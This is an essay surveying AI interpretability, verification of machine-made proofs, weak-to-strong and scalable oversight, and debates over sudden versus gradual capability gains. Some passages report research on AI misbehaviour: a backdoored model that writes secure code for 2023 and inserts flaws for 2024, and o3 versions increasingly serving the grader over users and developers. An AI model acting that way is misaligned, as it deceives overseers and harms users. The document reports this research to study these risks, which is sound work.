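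A circuit is a small set of components and connections that does a particular job. To test a proposed circuit or feature, researchers change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a clear success by Arditi and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. Removing the pattern made a model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more often. Such interventions matter because a network can contain information it never uses, so finding the information doesn't show that the network uses it.

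There are good reasons to distrust some of these results. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on a trained network and on one filled with random numbers, which has learned nothing. Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can also find different features.

Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the activity everywhere outside it and measuring how closely the model's output still matches the original, but this changes the surroundings in which the circuit operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on four language tasks. The score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Choosing at random would be wrong half the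 time, so the score is informative, though far from reliable.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more optimistic. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that he examined the open model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% of its neurons (single units in the network) had one main job, while only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He attributes much of the apparent disorder to weak tools. If he is right, much of today's opacity is temporary, but researchers who knew each neuron's job would still need to work out how millions of them work together.

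Researchers at Anthropic could explain only part of how one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

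### A tiny network with a known answer for every input

Nobody can check an explanation of how a large model works against a known correct answer. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by inventing a small game and training networks with only 48 internal units each to predict it.

In each round the network receives a board with four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. The board is low if that total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board switches a hidden setting on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. While the setting is off, the next board will be low, neutral or high with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. While it is on, the probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%. The network has to output these probabilities without being told about the totals.

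Tsiokos then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal activity to see which totals it could recover. It recovered the total 97 to 98% of the time for slot 1, but only 5 to 10% of the time for the other slots. So training had made the useful total easy to recover and did little to make the others recoverable.

The networks' average error was tiny, under 0.0003 bits, but on some specially constructed sequences of boards their probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. That error is as large as the difference between the setting being on and off, so in the worst cases a network did as badly as if it had the setting backwards.

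Many of the errors came from boards near the cutoffs, where a total of 12 counts as low and 13 as neutral. Feeding the networks a learned calculation of the totals cut the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. With exact totals, the networks misread at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards when every possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Some wrong predictions remained even with exact totals, and Tsiokos could not explain them.

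The intervention test also failed. In a version of the game where all five totals mattered, Tsiokos replaced the activity for one total with activity from another board. The swap also disturbed the other totals, so it could not show that the network used the total being tested.

Tsiokos does not give a percentage of behaviour explained. But he explained only part of the networks' failures, even though he had every correct answer and the networks were small enough to study completely. A model with billions of parameters is unlikely to be easier to explain, although large models may turn out to be more orderly than tiny ones.

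### What the laboratories say

The leading companies admit much of this. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Pierucci and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described advanced AI as an "alien mind", meaning that it comes from a process quite unlike biology and has a different mix of abilities.

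Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, suggest that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character, and that further training selects one, the helpful assistant. If so, people could understand the assistant's goals and habits in roughly human terms. But the researchers also describe a rival hypothesis, in which the underlying model has goals of its own and merely plays the assistant. In that case, they say, the model's psychology could be "alien or inscrutable". Anthropic does not understand its model fully enough to rule out either hypothesis.

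### Concepts with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model might use a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate the representation, measure when it is active and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, but still be unable to say what it represents.

Part of their case is a mathematical argument that an infinite set of internal states has more properties than there are descriptions. Every description a person could write is a finite string of letters, so one could list them all, starting with the shortest. But no list can contain every property of the states. Given any list of properties, one can number some of the states and define a new property that disagrees with the first listed property about state 1, with the second about state 2, and so on. The new property therefore differs from every property on the list.

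This argument is correct but proves little about real models. It also implies that whole numbers have properties nobody can describe, and mathematicians manage well without them. Moreover, a real model has only finitely many states, because computers store numbers to a limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use such concepts.

Their complaint about existing methods is more persuasive. To look for a representation of truthfulness, researchers typically collect statements they have labelled true or false and search for activity that separates them. This search can only find concepts people already have, even if the model contains others. These critics would rather locate representations first and interpret them afterwards.

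The hard part would be distinguishing concepts that people cannot have from concepts they don't have yet. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the distinction in minutes. Nobody in 1800 had the concept of entropy, but students now learn it every year. If every attempt to describe a representation fails in 2026, people might still learn to describe it later, as they did with entropy. The failures would therefore be good evidence that the representation is opaque for now, but weak evidence that it is opaque in principle.

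### Predicting which traits training will favour

Breeders produced fast horses and docile dogs long before anyone knew about DNA. They knew which traits they were selecting, and could often predict the result without understanding the biology behind it. Some researchers hope to shape and predict AI systems in the same way.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned more reward. Suppose 1% of attempts show some trait, such as double-checking an answer, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.1. After about 48 rounds, half of all attempts will show it. If the trait started in 0.01% of attempts, reaching half would take about 97 rounds, only twice as long. A trait that is very hard to notice at the start can therefore become common if training rewards it consistently.

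Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this idea into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training setups. They hope developers will be able to find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait instead of correcting the trait afterwards.

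The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings. A trick for one video game earns reward only when that game comes up, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in every setting. If the prediction is right, the varied training that gives a system broad abilities also encourages this habit, which its makers may not want.

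The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some evidence that such forecasts can work.

Its formula predicts that reward rises in proportion to the spread in reward among a model's attempts at the same task. If every attempt earns the same reward, learning stops because training has nothing to select. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs, which accounts for a little over 60% of the variation. But these were gains in qualities the developers had chosen to reward, and those should be easier to predict than a trait nobody was looking for.

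Predictions about unintended traits are less well supported. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and used made-up documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo was trained differently, so the original result may still be right about o3, but nobody can yet predict which models will develop the trait.

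### Opacity without generality, and generality without opacity

The history of neural networks is evidence against treating the makers' ignorance as a sign that a machine has become generally intelligent or is about to. Barez and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 how a small network could spread one concept over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman needed a statistical method to follow what a simple network was doing as it processed a sentence word by word. By 1996 other researchers had extracted tables of rules from some small networks. None of these networks was remotely general. They were hard to understand because they had learned their tasks, and Tsiokos's networks, which can play only one game, are hard to understand for the same reason.

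A general system could also be transparent in principle. No definition of AGI rules this out, though nobody has built such a system, and researchers have some ideas about how to get closer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures how long a chain of reasoning a network can carry out before it has to write anything down in readable form. A network with a low limit could still solve long problems, but it would have to write down most of its reasoning. This helps only if the written reasoning accurately reflects how the system reached its answer and people can follow it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried another approach, training small language models with nearly all their connections set to zero. They could then trace the few connections a model used to choose the right closing quotation mark, but such models need far more computing for the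 same ability.

Building AGI would not necessarily end this ignorance either. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) quotes researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that people might build AGI without discovering any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. A company could reach any of the milestones in the definitions by scaling up a method it already had, and understand intelligence no better than before.

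Even a perfectly transparent superintelligence would remain unpredictable in Vinge's sense. Its makers could not predict the steps of its reasoning, even though they could check each one afterward.

### Why the ignorance matters more in a general system

The best reply is that all this is true, but the makers' ignorance can become more serious without being new. Elman's network put nobody in danger. A system that writes software, advises patients and runs experiments can do harm in many more ways, and its makers' ignorance extends to all of them.

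People often rely on things they don't understand if they have tested them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieved pain. Testing was a reasonable substitute for understanding because aspirin does only a few things, patients' bodies work in much the same way, and the drug can't behave differently during a trial.

A general system weakens each of these supports. Tsiokos could test all 24,435 of his boards, but even a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words, so testers of a language model can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type. People also use general systems for new purposes, so future cases may not resemble the tested ones.

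A capable model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises naturally, but it does show that a model can behave well in tests and still have a hidden fault. For this reason, Barez and colleagues think that behavioural tests should be combined with methods that examine a model's internal workings.

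Ratti argues that even when scientists can't follow what happens inside a network, they keep control over other parts of the work. He also treats control as a matter of degree, which grows as people get better at checking that a tool meets their standards and tracing how it reached its results. This is convincing where experts agree on the standards and have time to apply them. It is less convincing for a system that acts across many fields faster than anyone can review. As Wiener worried, people may not understand what such a machine is doing until it has finished its task.

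## When people can check a result but not understand it

Once a machine has finished its work, people can examine what it produced even if they can't follow the network that produced it. A proof or a chess move is much easier to inspect than billions of parameters. What people can do with such a result falls into three stages:

- Understood: some people can explain why the result is right, and could use the idea elsewhere.
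- Checkable: people can establish that the result is right, but nobody can explain why.
- Out of reach: people can neither explain the result nor establish whether it is right.

Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, gives a simple example of the gap between checking and understanding. Anyone can check that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them. Someone who writes the list forwards, with the same list backwards underneath, gets a hundred columns that each add up to 101, so twice the sum is 10,100. This person knows why the answer is 5,050 and can work out the sum of the numbers up to 1,000 in a few seconds.

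The same result can be at different stages in different years, because the stages depend on what people know at the time.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Chess players could see from AlphaZero's wins that its moves were good, but they did not know the reasons for many of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted some of those reasons and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

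Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v₁, v₂ and so on, for which the score

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They kept the weights as small as possible in total, which tends to set most of them to zero. The remaining weights pick out something that the chosen line has more of, such as space for White's pieces. The researchers also looked for things that the chosen line avoided.

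Many of these patterns could have been familiar ideas or could have applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each pattern, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not already know the idea and trained it on positions that showed the pattern strongly. They kept the pattern only if that version improved on new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the patterns. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games did not account for them better than human games did.

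Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from very few puzzles, 12 in each round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together the four went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle.

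In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king and made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea clever. On puzzles about this concept, the same player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

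The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, and it counted answers as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero's. It also tested only concepts that the researchers had already taught to another network. It is decent evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned, but it gives little indication of how much they could learn.

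### A disproof that people digested in a day

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A well-chosen square grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he thought the largest possible number of pairs would grow more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points for which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero.

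Erdős's grid amounts to using the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Choosing a richer number system and taking more and more of its points is the natural next step, but it only gives Erdős's result again. The model instead kept the limit on the size of the numbers fixed and used richer and richer number systems.

Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published their own version on the day OpenAI announced the result. Their paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a proof that takes only a few pages. The model had used many prime numbers at a step where one was enough. In their version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n, the number of points, would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2, and nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing it.

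Two of the nine give reasons to think the proof was never far from human reach. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one a month earlier. Victor Wang points out that the argument was fairly easy to check because it was short, and that people may be less willing to check a longer one.

Computer scientists have gone through much the same process with algorithms. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A company laying cable between towns could sort the possible links by price, then build each one that joins towns not yet connected. But for a large network, sorting takes longer than reading the list. The new algorithm takes time proportional to the number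 of links. A 1995 algorithm was already that fast on average, but it relied on random choices, which people had been trying for decades to avoid. The three researchers credit an AI model with the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, cited their algorithm within days.

*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with the first version of an algorithm for choosing a tree that doesn't overload any link in a network. The human researchers replaced one part of the algorithm and simplified another. These changes are good evidence that they understood it, since it is hard to improve a part without knowing what it does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people can also ask a model to do the simplifying.

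### The proof that nobody had read

Long before language models, mathematicians accepted results they couldn't fully follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. People understood the strategy but could only check the cases. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts Haken saying that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but that nobody wanted to see it.

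OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow seemed to go further, because a machine had also assembled the strategy. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proof shows that when a fluid starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

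It is easy to make the speed unlimited if the force can be anything, because someone can write down almost any flow, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the force. The difficulty is keeping that force smooth while the speed grows without limit. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that narrows as it speeds up, with rapid pulses added to cancel the part of the force that would not be smooth.

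Shortly after the announcement of OpenAI's proof, Gamburd wrote that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read all 166 pages of it. The Lean version was 616,000 lines long. He distinguished a proof that nobody has read from one that nobody could read. Mathematicians rely every day on theorems they have not checked, but somebody with the right training could go through the argument and explain it. Gamburd compared this trust to accepting a promissory note, and he thought people could probably still redeem the note for OpenAI's proof by working through it.

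Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, soon rewrote the construction of the vortex in a more readable form in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026). They claimed no original mathematics. Part I runs to about 180 pages, more than OpenAI's whole manuscript, because it spells out the calculations and explains how the pieces fit together. *Part II* (2026) covers the pulses.

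On 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, Lei and Ren posted *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). It drops several stages of the original construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite procedure. The report that nobody had read the proof is out of date, because by the end of November at least a few specialists understood a result that people could only check in September.

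### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed logical rules. If the checking program works properly, the formal statement at the end is a theorem, even if the person or machine that wrote the proof is unreliable or dishonest.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. People still have to check that the statement matches what they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. If someone formalised the Navier–Stokes result but forgot to require the force to stay smooth, Lean would still accept a proof. The theorem would be almost worthless, because an unlimited force can easily produce unlimited speed.

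Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. Gamburd reproduces one of OpenAI's final statements, which is only a few lines of code. A reader also has to check the definitions behind it, such as what counts as a smooth solution, but not the hundreds of thousands of lines of argument.

Attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture went wrong in more subtle ways. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated system that needed number theory nobody had yet written in Lean. It filled the gap with placeholders that the checker accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished a formal proof by assuming the two deepest results it needed, so Lean verified only that the conjecture is false if those results are true. Mathematicians have good reason to believe them, but that confidence comes from people's earlier work and not from the checker.

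A checker also does not explain why a theorem is true. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, illustrates this with two examples from nineteenth-century algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Lean could have certified Abel's proof, but that would not have given mathematicians Galois's explanation.

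### Advice that no program can check

Most important questions cannot be settled by checking a proof. Suppose a government asks a model how to reform its pensions, or a laboratory asks which of ten research projects to fund. People can read the model's arguments, but a persuasive argument can be wrong. They can wait for the outcome, but that may take twenty years, and they cannot start over, as a chess player can, to see what the rejected options would have done.

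Park proposes that AI systems giving advice with serious consequences should have to put their most important claims into a form a computer can check. A model could then prove, for example, that its pension plan is the cheapest one that meets every promise, given certain forecasts of wages and lifespans. But Park acknowledges that a proof can be valid even if its premises are false or the objective is wrong. The pension proof would not show that the forecasts were right or that the cheapest plan was the one to choose.

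The rest depends on people's judgement, and they may know less than the system they are judging. This matters during training too, when people mark some of a model's answers. A model can learn to do better than its judge if the judge's mistakes are random. If three independent judgements are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and a model trained on thousands of judgements can average out errors in a similar way. But if a judge consistently prefers confident answers, more training on its judgements teaches the model to sound confident.

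Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of human judges. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. They then trained GPT-4 on those labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model taught by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

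Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when taught with correct answers but 75% when taught by the weak model. The strong model has then recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 nearly reached the level of GPT-3.5 with a teacher no better than GPT-2, after researchers adjusted the training to give its own answers more weight. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. That is discouraging, because judging advice is more like choosing between replies than like answering a quiz question.

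A later study, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), measured how oversight fails as the gap in ability widens. The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. They measured the gap on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage expects to score about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved finding a flaw hidden in computer code.

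These figures describe particular games and a simplified model of oversight, so they are not forecasts for real institutions. In both studies, the researchers could also score the results, whereas a government reforming pensions would have no correct answers to score against.

### Whether understanding can catch up

The results of 2026 support the optimists so far. People explained the unit-distance disproof within a day and the Navier–Stokes proof within three months. Long and difficult proofs are also not new to mathematics. The proof by Klainerman and his colleagues that certain black holes are stable runs to well over two thousand pages. Klainerman expects machines to do more of the technical work while people look for the ideas that give it meaning, much as natural scientists already rely on computers for calculation.

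Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. He argues that training rewards any proof the checker accepts, so a clear proof gets no more reward than an incomprehensible one. This is a good reason to expect obscure proofs, but developers could change the incentive by also rewarding proofs that people or other models find easy to follow. The reward would then partly depend on a judge's opinion, which would cause other problems.

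Progress on the Navier–Stokes proof may also have been quick partly because the agents built on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, so specialists already knew much of the background. Gamburd describes a harder test that Peter Sarnak has proposed, in which a system with no access to human mathematics would have to settle a famous conjecture of Ramanujan's by itself. Sarnak expects the system to fail. If it succeeded, mathematicians might know that the conjecture was true but have no familiar ideas to help them understand the proof.

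Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who wrote about the unit-distance disproof, suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Its difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

where k is the number of yes-or-no hints an expert would need and t is the time the expert would then take to complete the proof. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ combinations. Ten hints replace about a thousand combinations, and thirty replace about a billion. Gowers guesses that the unit-distance disproof needed a fairly short list of hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". If so, it is not surprising that experts absorbed it quickly, and their success is weak evidence about proofs that would need a long list.

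Even if people could understand any single result, they might not have time to understand them all. Klainerman reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts on one day in October 2026. If there were 300, and each took two specialists 80 days, the work would take one person about 130 years. Most are probably much easier than the Navier–Stokes proof, but AI systems will produce more of them. Park wants mathematical institutes to pay people specifically to explain machine-made proofs, though mathematicians would still have to choose which proofs are worth explaining.

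Better machines might make results easier to understand. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and Klainerman criticises him for it. Tsimerman expects AI to produce insightful definitions as well as proofs, and a good definition can make a long, baffling proof much shorter and clearer. If he is right, people might understand more mathematics than they do now while discovering almost none of it themselves.

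### Whether "out of reach" would work as a threshold

Producing results that people can neither understand nor check isn't enough to show that a machine has surpassed its makers, though some people might say it is. Nonsense can meet that standard too. A program that printed random predictions about the year 2500 would meet it today. To count as an achievement, a result would also have to be right, and nobody could establish that if people can't check it.

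People could rely on a system's record instead. If a model's forecasts had come true for ten years, people would have good reason to trust its next forecast before they could check it. But the record is evidence only about questions that people eventually settled. A system could answer those questions well and others poorly, or it could behave well until the stakes were high enough.

The threshold would also come at very different times in different fields, and often not in order of the systems' ability. Voters already struggle to check an economist's advice, so a model of ordinary ability could give policy advice that they couldn't evaluate. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean could still verify the work of a far more capable system. People would lose the ability to check its work only if the proofs became too long for any computer, or if the theorems used concepts that nobody could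 learn. In the second case, Lean could still confirm that a statement followed from the axioms, but people would not understand the statement.

Wiener's worry is more useful when applied to each decision, by asking whether people would discover the machine's mistake in time to do anything about it. An engineer can test a model of a machine's bridge design before anyone drives across the bridge, but a government that follows a machine's advice in a war may get only one attempt.

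## Whether abilities arrive suddenly or by degrees

The time people have to catch a machine's mistakes depends partly on whether its abilities arrive with warning. Some people expect a definite moment when machines become generally intelligent or overtake their makers, while others expect only steady improvement. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other, because "a sudden transition" may mean any of four things.

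| Claim | A case where only this claim is true |
|---|---|
| the word has a sharp boundary | A woman becomes a centenarian on her hundredth birthday, though she is much the same as she was the day before. |
| the ability jumps above its earlier trend | In 1889 the Eiffel Tower, at about 300 metres, nearly doubled the previous height record of 169. Parisians had watched it go up for two years. |
| the change is fast | Bacteria in a flask double every twenty minutes, exactly on trend, and nobody outside the laboratory is affected. |
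| the consequences change abruptly | A rope loses a strand a month for years, and one afternoon it drops its load. |

An AI system can also cross a sharp boundary without a large change in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI sets the boundary at a score of 100%, which a system might reach by getting slightly better at remembering shopping lists.

### The heap

An ancient puzzle poses a problem for the first claim. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either.

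The same argument can be made about tasks instead of grains. A system that can do one cognitive task is not an AGI, and learning one more task never seems to turn a system into an AGI, so even a system that could do everything a person can would not be an AGI.

Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the paradox of the heap. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but nobody can know it. Others think that "this is a heap" is neither true nor false in the middle cases, or that it becomes true by degrees. On all these views, a million grains still make a heap. So if nobody can name the day on which AGI arrived, that would show only that the word is vague, like most words, and not that it is meaningless or that AGI hasn't arrived.

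A threshold like the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile only makes the word precise. The machines would improve in the same way if the institute had chosen the 80th.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table also includes a hundred-step task for comparison.

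| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the long task would see no progress while accuracy on single steps rose from 0.80 to 0.95, and then the model would suddenly succeed. Testing the single steps as well would have let them anticipate that success.

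If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles that number. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task the model can complete grows exponentially without any breakthrough.

A mistake in real work can do less harm than this, because a worker who notices it can go back and fix it, or more harm, because one misunderstanding at the start may spoil every later step.

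### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about such jumps in connection with the size of models. The average penalty for wrong predictions during training falls smoothly as developers use more computing, along a curve called a scaling law. In its simplest form,

penalty = a × (computing)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a value of b near 0.05, which means that ten times the computing cuts the penalty by about 11%. Genewein and colleagues call such laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. But a developer who knows the average penalty in advance still doesn't know which skills the model will have.

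Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples.

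In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps might be a mirage, arguing that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets four digits right scores zero, the same as a model that gets none right. Marking each digit separately may reveal a smooth rise.

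Strict scoring does explain many of the graphs in which abilities seem to arrive suddenly, but sometimes only a fully correct answer is useful. A bank customer who needs to know their balance can't use a figure with four correct digits out of five.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate stages of training on two large multiple-choice exams. They recorded whether each model chose the correct answer and the probability it gave to that answer, which can change smoothly. Both measures began to improve only after the training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, had fallen below a certain level. Because the loss falls gradually, this is more of a bend than a leap, but extrapolating from the results before the bend would have given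 badly wrong predictions.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation for some of the flat stretches. On some tests, as models grew, they at first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones, and the two trends cancelled out in the average. The paper uses the separate trends to predict when the average will start to rise.

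Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. In some runs, ability jumped suddenly with scale, while in others it improved steadily. Individual models tended either to learn a skill or to miss it, but the chance of learning it could change continuously with size. A laboratory that trains one enormous model may therefore be surprised by a new ability, even if the odds of it appearing had been rising smoothly for years.

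None of this work rules out sudden jumps in a particular skill. But general intelligence covers many skills, and if they arrive at different times, overall ability can rise fairly smoothly.

### Progress measured in hours of human work

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to follow that progress across many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group calculates it:

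1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.
2. METR runs the AI model about six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

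A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. The people in the comparison were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and perhaps take someone who already knew the code much less.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
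| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate of 129 days for models released after 2023, with a likely range of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows sevenfold a year. This growth is extremely fast but mostly on trend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had sped up without any very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

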